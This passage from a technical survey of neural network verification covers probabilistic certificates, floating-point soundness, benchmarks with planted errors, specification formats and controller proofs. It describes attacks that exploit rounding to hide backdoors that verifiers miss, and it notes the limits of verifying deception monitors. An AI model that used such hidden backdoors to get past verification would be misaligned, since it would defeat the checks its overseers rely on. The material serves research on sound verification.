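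A certificate around a text's embeddings covers no real text except the original if its radius is smaller than the distance to any other token's embedding. Models of this kind also generate their answers one token at a time, so a certificate for the next token covers only one step. Guaranteeing a 100-token answer would require 100 certificates, each for a longer input than the last.

### Guarantees from random samples

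Some methods only need to run the network, so they work with almost any architecture. Their guarantees are probabilistic.

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and returns the class that the network chooses most often. This vote is in effect a new classifier. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the winning class with probability p above 1/2, then the result of the vote can't change for any input within a distance of

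σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this distance is about 1.16. It limits the overall size of a change, not the change to each pixel.

We can only estimate p from a sample. If the network assigns the same class to all 10,000 noisy copies, then p is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a distance of 1.6. If the estimate is right, the guarantee holds for every input within that distance. But it applies to the vote, not to the original network, and each certified answer takes thousands of runs.

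Conformal methods give a weaker guarantee. Suppose we run a network on 999 random inputs from a region and record the largest output. For any network, whatever its structure, the chance that another random input from the same distribution gives a larger output is at most 1 in 1,000. This provides very little assurance about an input that an attacker has chosen. NNV includes a conformal method for networks and inputs that are too large for its star sets, and Kaulen and colleagues note that the method's guarantees are only probabilistic.

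*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) combines sampling with linear bounds. The method estimates the limits on hidden neurons from random inputs, then draws the usual lines using these narrower limits. It builds on a result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. With n random inputs, the probability that a neuron exceeds its largest sampled value on more than a share q of the input region is at most (1 − q)^n. Being 99% sure that this share is no more than 0.1% requires 4,603 samples.

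But in a high-dimensional region, that last 0.1% can contain much larger values. The first section described a neuron with 784 inputs and weights of size 0.1, whose pre-activation rises by 7.84 if an attacker moves every input by 0.1 in the worst direction. Among 4,603 inputs sampled uniformly from the same box, the largest rise would be about 0.6. Lines drawn for the smaller range can be wrong at the attacker's input.

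Marzari and colleagues note that Wilks's result doesn't limit the size of the violations, and they add theorems from extreme value theory to limit it. In this example the true limit is about 13 times the sampled one, so any correction would have to be very large. They report certified radii up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case methods, with at least 99% confidence, but say the two kinds of guarantee are fundamentally different.

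SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition, searches for a network's largest and smallest outputs by sampling, without using its weights. It reports a property as true if the values it finds satisfy the constraint, so it can miss a counterexample. It gave correct answers for all 32 properties of the lattice networks, including those with up to 67 million parameters. On the image generators it gave 19 correct answers out of 21, and the competition penalised the other two. Sound tools refuted 12 of those properties and SobolBox only 10, so it probably missed two counterexamples and reported the properties as true.

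## How a certificate can be wrong

A verifier can certify a property that the deployed network violates. The proof may treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the deployed network rounds nearly every result. The verifier also rounds, which can make its bounds slightly too tight. Verifiers are also large programs and may contain bugs.

### When the order of addition matters

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision, the 64-bit format, represents every whole number up to 2^53 exactly, but just above that it represents only the even ones. Adding 1 to 2^53 gives 2^53 again, because the computer rounds the result to a number it can store.

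Suppose a neuron adds the four numbers 1, 1, 2^53 and −2^53. The exact sum is 2.

| Order of addition | Result in double precision |
|---|---|
| 1 + 1 + 2^53 − 2^53 | 2 |
| 2^53 + 1 + 1 − 2^53 | 0 |

In the top row, the two ones are added together before the large number is included, and 2^53 + 2 is even, so it is stored exactly. In the bottom row, each 1 is added separately and lost to rounding. The exact network therefore satisfies the property "the output is above 1", but a deployed network that adds in the bottom row's order does not.

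The order of arithmetic operations depends on the hardware, the software library and even the number of inputs processed together, and on parallel processors it can vary from run to run. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) therefore call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds cover the outputs the network would give in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they cover every output the deployed network can produce.

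### Attacks that exploit rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images on which a verified network fails. They used MIPVerify, the exact verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, on two small image classifiers. They darkened each image until it was only just robust according to the verifier, then searched for the permitted change that brought the margin closest to zero. Finally, they added random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel until the deployed network's classification changed.

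They tried 32 images from each of two datasets with five ways of computing the convolutions, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. On a graphics processor, they succeeded in 32 of 64 cases with Winograd convolution, a fast method, and in eight of 64 with plain matrix multiplication. The two methods give identical results in exact arithmetic.

MIPVerify's solver also uses floating point, so some of the 82 images may be counterexamples for the exact network too. All 82 come from images chosen to be barely robust, and a typical certificate has more room for error. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the darkened ones, so its loose bounds gave it a safety margin.

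An attacker who supplies the network can exploit rounding errors without a borderline image. Jia and Rinard built a network with two scores, one fixed at 0.0000001 and the other produced by a neuron whose bias was just low enough to keep it off. CROWN calculated that this neuron was always off and certified the network. But in all five implementations, Jia and Rinard found inputs for which rounding errors pushed the neuron's output above 0.0000001 and changed the answer.

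Szász and colleagues hid backdoors in a digit classifier. A neuron adds up a list like the one above, and the result determines whether the rest of the network classifies normally. An active backdoor cut accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. One of the backdoored networks, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, was 0.11% accurate when it received one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it received ten.

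They made three backdoors that react to the order of addition and tested them in eight environments. They also ran ten verifier set-ups on the networks, including DeepZ, DeepPoly and β-CROWN.

| Backdoor | Environments that activated it, of 8 | Verifier set-ups that missed it, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest to detect | 5 | 0 |
| Harder | 1 | 6 |
| Hardest | 0 | 10 |

The verifiers missed the hardest backdoor, which is a gap in their guarantee, but no environment activated it. All ten set-ups also missed a backdoor that reacts to the choice between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, which did work in practice.

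In 2021, Zombori and colleagues published a different attack, which causes numerical errors in the verifier's optimisation solver. In Szász and colleagues' tests, it worked against MIPVerify and two other verifiers that use such solvers, but not against DeepZ, DeepPoly or the 64-bit versions of β-CROWN. Resistance to this attack is an advantage of pure bound propagation, though α,β-CROWN loses some of it by using mixed-integer programming on smaller networks.

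### Rounding outward

Directed rounding is the standard remedy in interval arithmetic for the verifier's own errors. The verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so rounding can only widen the interval and the exact result always stays inside. In the example above, a verifier that starts from 2^53 gets the interval from 0 to 4, which contains both the exact sum and the wrong one.

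If the verifier adds the two ones first, though, no rounding is needed and the result is exactly 2. That is correct for the network computed in exact arithmetic, but it excludes the 0 that a deployed network may produce. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if the deployed network adds in one fixed order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. This guarantee fails if the order is unknown. They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard, and they expect practically sound verification to take a prohibitive amount of computation without strong assumptions about the deployment.

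For ordinary sums this seems too pessimistic, because a verifier needs only a limit on the error, not the worst order. A standard result in numerical analysis says that if a computer adds n products p₁, ..., pₙ in any order, then to a close approximation

error ≤ n × u × (|p₁| + ... + |pₙ|),

where u is 2^−53 in double precision and 2^−24 in single precision. For the four numbers above, the limit is about 8, so an interval of that radius around the exact sum includes 0. For a neuron with 784 inputs between 0 and 1 and weights of size 0.1, the limit in single precision is about 0.004. By comparison, an attacker who moves every input by 0.1 can shift the same neuron by 7.84. A verifier would have to add such an allowance at every layer, and the allowances could build up with depth.

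This limit assumes a known precision and ordinary addition. Winograd convolution combines inputs before multiplying them, so it would need a separate error analysis. Jia and Rinard make the same objection to existing verifiers that round outward, and suggest stating which implementations these verifiers' results cover.

Outward rounding is harder on graphics processors. They have instructions that round in a chosen direction, but verifiers generally use ready-made matrix routines, which round to the nearest value and have their own order of addition. LeCates and Wu write that Luna, like other leading tools, is sound only "modulo floating-point rounding". In 2025, PyRAT's developers claimed floating-point soundness without qualification, and the tool ran in the competition on a machine without a graphics processor. In 2026 it ran on a machine with one, and Ladner and colleagues reproduce a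 narrower claim of floating-point soundness "on CPU".

Another approach removes the rounding errors from the network. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the activations to multiples of a number s₀ and the weights to multiples of s₁, so that every exact sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the rounding error in a computed sum is always less than half of s₀s₁, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum, whatever the order of the additions. They note that there is much less research on training and verifying such networks than on training and verifying ordinary ones.

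### Counterexamples that almost work

Rounding also affects the check on a counterexample, which is a single run of the network. In the 2025 competition, some tools reported outputs that differed from the ones computed by ONNX Runtime, the program the organisers used to run the networks. Kaulen and colleagues discarded the reported outputs and recomputed them from the inputs.

Earlier competitions also accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance, which can make a true property appear false. In the example network, y never exceeds 2, so the claim y < 2.00005 is true. If inputs could exceed their limits by 0.0001, then x1 = 1.0001 and x2 = 0 would give y = 2.0002 and seem to refute the claim. A competition could then accept one tool's proof and another tool's refutation of the same property.

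The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on inputs, and the organisers run every counterexample with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output misses the forbidden range by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its result can't count against a tool that reported a proof, so contradictory answers can both earn points. For example, if the property is y < 2.00005, a tool that reports the input (1, 0) as a counterexample is wrong but gets full points, because the output y = 2 is within 0.0001 of the forbidden range.

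Ladner and colleagues count results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Penalised results | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Sentence classifiers (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Sentence classifiers (86) |
| nnenum | 58 | Sentence classifiers (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU (14) |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift (7) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators (2) |
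| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

These totals mix errors of very different importance. A false proof could lead someone to rely on an unsafe network, while a badly written counterexample may only make a correct answer look wrong. The bug in how Agate wrote its counterexamples can't explain all of its penalties, because at least 14 were for properties that α,β-CROWN proved. If those proofs are right, Agate reported violations that don't exist.

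SuperSimple's 14 penalties may come from false proofs. If the SAT ReLU networks resemble the encoding described earlier, the best lower bound on y2 without splitting is exactly 0, but a proof needs a bound above 0. A tiny rounding error, or a program that accepts 0, would then produce a false proof that a solvable formula has no solution. The same fault could explain how SuperSimple got 31 other formulas right without splitting.

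### Tests with known answers

For most competition problems, nobody knows in advance whether the property holds, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless some tool finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench avoids this by using networks with planted errors. Zhou and colleagues train each network to give wrong answers at chosen inputs and correct answers almost everywhere else. Any tool that reports a proof for a property with a planted error is wrong. The benchmark includes fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

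α,β-CROWN's team supplied the version used in the 2026 competition, which had 60 properties of two networks. α,β-CROWN proved 14 properties, refuted 45 and received its only penalty on the remaining one. PyRAT also proved 14 but refuted only seven, and received no penalty. A tool could avoid penalties on this set and still have wrong bounds for softmax or sigmoids, because the two networks contain only affine layers and ReLUs.

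Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built problems in which the property is true. Some of their networks are convex in the relevant scores, so checking the corners of the box settles the answer, as in the small example network. Others contain many pairs of the form

ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), with b greater than c.

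Each difference is at least 0 for every s, but a verifier that bounds the two ReLUs separately can get a negative lower limit.

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 problems, and several reported violations that don't exist. They attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. Some occurred when the radius of the input region was 99.9% of the largest radius at which the network is robust. In a separate test with a radius slightly above that limit, where the property is false, they found a bug that made a popular verifier report false proofs. The verifier mishandled output constraints joined by "or", which robustness properties with several rival classes require. The developers have since fixed the bug.

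Some of the 225 answers are themselves subject to rounding. For 31 problems, the exact radius comes from mixed-integer programming, whose solvers usually work in floating point. For 22 polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues searched numerically for a counterexample from 50 random starting points and accepted the problem if they found none, which doesn't prove that none exists.

### A verifier written with an AI coding tool

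Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. Vibecheck combines zonotopes, star sets, tuned slopes, mixed-integer programming and a case-splitting search that runs on a graphics processor. It came second in the 2026 competition and had no penalties. PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v also had none.

The competition gives good evidence that Vibecheck's refutations are correct, because the organisers ran the network on every counterexample. The evidence for its proofs is weaker, because a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The best test of its proofs is therefore how Vibecheck handled false properties whose counterexamples it could not find.

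The results on each benchmark show that α,β-CROWN refuted at least 22 properties that Vibecheck did not. Vibecheck didn't report a proof of any of them, assuming that α,β-CROWN's counterexamples were valid without the tolerance. If we treat the 22 as a random sample, zero errors is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-proof rate of up to 13% on such properties. The sample is also an easy test, because 14 of the properties concern traffic-sign classifiers, on which no tool proved anything, and Vibecheck may have run out of time on them.

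Agreement with other verifiers is further evidence, but tools that use the same methods can make the same mistakes, and a coding model may reproduce errors from public code. Many of the benchmarks were also public from earlier years, so developers could adjust a program until its answers matched the known results. The same limits apply to hand-written programs. The bugs that Zhou and colleagues found were in established verifiers, some of which had already done well in competitions.

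### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could avoid the need for trust in its code by giving, along with each "holds", a certificate for a much simpler program to check. For branch and bound, this would contain the tree of cases and, for each final case, the numbers behind its bound. These are the slopes of the lower lines and the multipliers for the split conditions. The checker would confirm that

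- the cases together cover the whole input region,
- every slope lies between 0 and 1 and no multiplier is negative,
- the resulting bound satisfies the output constraint in every final case.

Every permitted choice of slopes and multipliers gives a valid bound, so the checker doesn't need to search or repeat the gradient steps. To prove y < 2.5 in the small example network, the certificate needs only the two splits and three final cases described earlier, and the checker confirms that the bound in each case is at most 2.

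Every floating-point weight is an exact fraction, so the checker can calculate without rounding. The verifier's rounding errors can then cause a certificate to fail the check, but not cause a false one to pass.

Deeper networks need longer certificates. The lines around a ReLU are valid only between its limits, so the checker also needs evidence for the limits on the hidden neurons. Case splitting lengthens certificates much more. On the small colour-image classifier described earlier, β-CROWN needed more than 200,000 cases per property on average, and about half of these would be final cases. With 1,000 four-byte numbers for each final case, one certificate would take about 0.4 gigabytes. Exact fractions also get longer with every multiplication, which slows the check. The verifier could shorten them by rounding its slopes and multipliers to a few digits, as long as the bound still proves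 the property.

Ladner and colleagues cite three papers on producing such proofs, published between 2022 and 2026. The most recent, by NeuralSAT's developers, also covers checking them. But the 2026 competition awarded points for an answer of "holds" without a proof, and its organisers describe requiring one as a longer-term goal.

The checker is also a program and can have bugs. Because it is small, its developers could prove it correct in a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The computer-checked theorems by Mao and colleagues establish what a relaxation can achieve but don't verify any tool's code. Even a verified checker would confirm only a statement about the network computed in exact arithmetic. To cover the deployed network, the certificate would also need a bound on that network's rounding error, and the proved margin would have to exceed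 that bound.

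## Which safety claims can be written as input and output bounds

A correct proof may have little to do with safety, because it covers only the property that someone wrote down. Writing that property means translating a safety claim about aircraft, roads or people into a statement about lists of numbers.

One of the engineers' claims about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks was that they never advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that this claim becomes an interval for each of the five input measurements and a constraint on the outputs. The system follows the advice with the lowest score, so the constraint is that "clear of conflict" doesn't have the lowest score.

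*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues) gives an example that takes more work. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. At each time step, a network receives the last two sensor readings of the car's sideways position and changes the car's sideways velocity. The claim is that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed changes by at most 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

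Let p and q be the car's current and previous positions, measured from the centre of the road, and let s and r be the sensor readings of them. With no steering and no change in the wind, the car would repeat its last move and end up at 2p − q. Steering shifts this position by the network's output c, and the wind shifts it by at most 1. The estimate 2s − r differs from 2p − q by at most 0.75, because the error in s counts twice. If the network always keeps c + 2s − r between −1.25 and 1.25, the next position is therefore within 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres of the centre, which is still on the road.

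The network has to do this only for readings within 3.25 metres of the centre, because a car on the road never produces readings outside that range. Each step keeps the car where the bound applies at the next step, so proving the bound for one run of the network proves that the car never leaves the road. Daggitt and colleagues checked this induction in Agda, a proof assistant, and used the verifier Marabou to check the bound on the network.

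The network receives readings rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so Marabou has to prove that 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y lies between 2.75 and 5.25 whenever x₀ and x₁ lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625. An expert on cars could not easily check that this is the right property, and a mistake in the rescaling could result in a valid proof of the wrong claim. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect the property in metres to its rescaled version. Their tool, Vehicle, lets the user write the property in metres and derives the rescaled version from it.

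### What the standard format can express

Most verifiers read properties in a language called VNN-LIB and the network from a separate ONNX file. A VNN-LIB 1.0 file names the inputs X0, X1 and so on and the outputs Y0, Y1 and so on, and lists the inequalities that a counterexample must satisfy. This format can express local robustness and the ACAS Xu properties, but not concisely. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

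Version 1.0 allows only one network, with one set of inputs and one set of outputs, and cannot refer to hidden neurons. Users worked around its limits by changing the network. Ladner and colleagues describe a controller for taxiing aircraft whose output should stay close to a linear function of its inputs. The format couldn't express a constraint that mixed inputs and outputs, so the designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer. A power-grid benchmark has sines and cosines built into the network because the format didn't have them.

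*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a version that allows several networks, several inputs and outputs for each, and constraints on hidden layers. The new version also requires a number type, such as 32-bit floating point, so a user can state which arithmetic the claim is about. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines exactly what each query means and formalises the definitions in Agda. In the 2026 competition, all 24 regular benchmarks came in both the old and new versions, and four of the six in the extended track came only in the new one.

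In both versions, a query describes a counterexample. A claim like "in every situation, some safe action is available" doesn't fit that form unless the user can list the possible actions.

### Running two copies side by side

Some claims compare two runs of a network. Monotonicity, for example, means that raising an input never lowers the output. Databases need this from networks that estimate how many records a search will return. Since it takes two inputs to violate monotonicity, we can join them into one longer input, run a copy of the network on each half and subtract the outputs. This turns monotonicity into a property of a single run of a larger network.

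In the small example network, y never falls when x1 rises. To prove this, we use two copies of the network, giving the first the inputs x1 and x2 and the second x1 + d and x2, where d ≥ 0 and x1 + d ≤ 1. Let D be the second output minus the first, so the property is D ≥ 0. Linear bounds put each output between 0 and 3, which gives only D ≥ −3. Tracing both copies back to their shared inputs gives D ≥ d − 2 with the best slopes, which is still too weak to prove the property.

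Bounding the difference between ReLU outputs proves the property more quickly than splitting the neurons into cases. For any two numbers a and b, ReLU(b) − ReLU(a) lies between 0 and b − a. In each hidden neuron, the second copy's pre-activation is larger than the first's by exactly d, so its output is larger by between 0 and d. Adding the increases from the two neurons puts D between 0 and 2d, which proves monotonicity.

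A verifier can use this rule only if it knows which neurons in the two copies correspond. Version 1.0 required users to merge the copies into one ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that this prevents verifiers from sharing bounds between the copies, and that the verified file is no longer the deployed one. In version 2.0, users can declare one network "equal-to" another.

Monotonicity, the claim that increasing an input never lowers the output, has no margin because an increase of zero leaves the output unchanged in every network. Splitting the inputs may therefore never complete the proof. A user can avoid this by requiring the increase to be at least some minimum, or by allowing a very small drop in the output.

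An equivalence claim is about two different networks, such as an original and a copy whose weights have been rounded to save memory. Suppose rounding changes the second neuron of the example from ReLU(x1 − x2) to ReLU(x1 − 0.9·x2). The two outputs never differ by more than 0.1, but bounding each neuron with separate lines proves only that they differ by at most 2. The rule for differences gives exactly 0.1, because the pre-activations differ by 0.1·x2. Version 2.0 has the declaration "isomorphic-to" for pairs of networks like these, which have the same structure but may have different weights. The 2026 competition's extended track included 50 monotonicity problems and 50 problems about isomorphic networks, all based on ACAS Xu.

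Global robustness also compares two runs. It requires any two sufficiently similar inputs to get the same answer. A classifier that gives more than one answer over a connected region can't meet this requirement, because its answer has to change somewhere in that region. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a weaker version that allows changes close to the boundary between classes.

### Following a controller through time

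A network that steers a machine takes the machine's state as input, outputs an action, and repeats this a fraction of a second later. Reachability analysis follows this loop from a set of initial states. At each step, it calculates a set that contains every possible next state, then uses that set as the start of the following step.

Errors in the bounds can build up quickly over many steps. Suppose a machine is at position x, with its target at 0, and at every step the controller adds −x/2 to x, which halves the distance to the target. If x lies between −r and r, the correction lies between −r/2 and r/2. Interval arithmetic puts their sum between −1.5r and 1.5r because it ignores that the correction always points towards the target. After ten steps the machine is within 0.001r of the target, but the interval extends to about 58r on each side. Linear bounds would be exact here, but real machines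 have nonlinear equations of motion, which add some error at every step.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 closed-loop benchmarks. The table gives proof times for three of the tools. CROWN-Reach bounds the controller with CROWN and the physics with polynomials, while CORA and JuliaReach use zonotopes for the controller.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers of the controller | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
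|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

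No controller had more than 1,000 neurons, and the results hardly changed from 2025 except in speed. The results depend heavily on the size of the starting set. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor property only after shrinking the starting set to a hundredth of its width in each of six dimensions, which leaves a trillionth of its volume. CROWN-Reach split the full set into 1,024 boxes. The property for a pole balanced on a cart required 500 control steps, and only CORA proved it, for a starting set 40% as wide as the full one in each dimension.

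Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking problem to its safety condition, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on distance. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the set of possible positions that CORA computes also "explodes over time" while the simulated spacecraft stays on course.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) put the controller and the physics for all time steps into a single graph to try to reduce the build-up of errors. Their tool, CLIPPER, starts with a box at each step and, where a box is too loose, traces linear bounds back to the initial state. It can also split the set of states midway through the run, which gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial states into the same number of pieces.

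On a version of the 2025 benchmarks in which the physics also moves in discrete steps, CLIPPER certified six of the eight properties that hold and computed the reachable sets for the four that don't. No tool solved the quadrotor or docking problems in this version, although CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the quadrotor property in continuous time.

The choice of physical model can change whether a property is true. Three tools proved that a controller keeps a pendulum within a given range of angles when the controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds and the pendulum moves continuously in between. The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, and in that model the same controller fails. Akinwande and colleagues also list the property as false in their discrete version. How well a closed-loop proof applies to a real machine therefore depends on how well the model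 matches that machine.

### Proving stability from a single step

The proof about the car on the windy road covered all future time without following the car step by step. Lyapunov functions extend this idea to stability, the claim that a machine returns to its target state. A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number that is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step reduces V by at least a fixed fraction κ, the machine approaches the target.

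Li and colleagues turn this into a property that α,β-CROWN can check over a box. Let g(x) be the state one step after x. For every x in the box, the verifier has to prove that

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in the box.

If the machine starts in the box with V below the threshold ρ, the second alternative applies, so the next state is also in the box and has a smaller V. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so after t steps V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value. In the example where the distance halves at each step, V(x) = |x| satisfies the condition with κ = 0.4, so it is enough to bound one step instead of computing the intervals that grew to 58r.

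At the target, both sides of the inequality are 0, so there is no margin, as with monotonicity at d = 0. The verifier can allow a tiny tolerance or leave out a small region around the target. If it leaves out a region, the proof shows only that the machine reaches that region and stays in it.

This method requires finding V, which is often another network trained together with the controller. The verifier then has to cover the whole region, which is hard with many state variables. The quadrotor in the 2026 competition's stability benchmark moves only in a vertical plane and has six state variables, half as many as the quadrotor in the table above. But a stability proof covers all future time and every starting state with V below ρ, while the reachability proof covers five seconds from one small set of starting states.

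The benchmark also replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof therefore holds only for that approximation, unless someone separately bounds its error.

### Claims that nobody knows how to write down

A critic can object that certificates cover the wrong things for many of the systems people worry about. Most certificates for image classifiers, for example, cover only small regions around chosen images. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a network needs to behave well only on inputs it will receive, but nobody has a mathematical definition of a set such as all photographs of pedestrians. Researchers therefore use small regions around known examples.

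Such regions cover almost none of the possible inputs. If each of 784 pixels can change by up to 0.1 in either direction on a scale from 0 to 1, one box fills about 10^−548 of the space of possible images, and a million boxes fill at most 10^−542. These figures exaggerate the problem because most of that space is meaningless noise, but a new photograph will still rarely fall inside any of the boxes. A verifier could check each new image when it arrives, but this would prove only that similar images get the same answer, and that answer may be wrong.

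Real threats need not be small changes to pixels. Moving a camera slightly can change many pixels by a large amount. One competition benchmark, MetaRoom, covers camera movement, but its radii are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera moves much further than that in normal use.

Larger regions would not help with harms such as deception, which have no known description in terms of output numbers. A language model outputs scores for possible next tokens, and no set of scores is deceptive in itself. For example, "All the tests passed" can be a lie only if some tests failed. A property would need an input region containing exactly the texts in which tests failed, and would have to exclude every misleading way of reporting the failure. To distinguish a lie from a mistake, it would also have to refer to what the model represents internally. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets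 users constrain hidden neurons, but they have to know which values to forbid.

### How far the replies go

One response is to define the input region with an image generator. The generator for the taxiing aircraft takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two values that control the surroundings. Bounds on these four inputs cover a range of views from the cockpit, including images that differ in thousands of pixels. Another benchmark uses a generator that slants handwritten digits to check whether a classifier still recognises them. These regions are much closer to real threats than bounds on individual pixels, but a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include a real runway with a puddle on it.

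Controllers can often be verified without restricting the inputs to small regions. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark, cersyve, that covers the entire bounded state space of control tasks with two to six state variables. Its properties require that every state in a set satisfies the safety constraints and that the machine never leaves this set. The critic's point about small regions doesn't apply here, and physical safety can be clearly described in numbers, but the model of the machine remains uncertain.

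A third approach is to verify a small monitor instead of the large system it guards. Verified classifiers, such as the competition's small sentence classifiers, have been suggested as filters to screen the inputs to larger language systems. Current verifiers can handle such a filter, but perhaps not the system behind it. This approach works best if the monitor alone can prevent the harm, as when a simple controller takes over before an aircraft gets too close to another.

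A verifier could prove that a deception monitor gives the same verdict throughout a region around a known example, which would show that the monitor is hard to fool with small changes to that example. It could not prove that the monitor catches deception in general unless somebody first specified numerically which inputs should trigger it.
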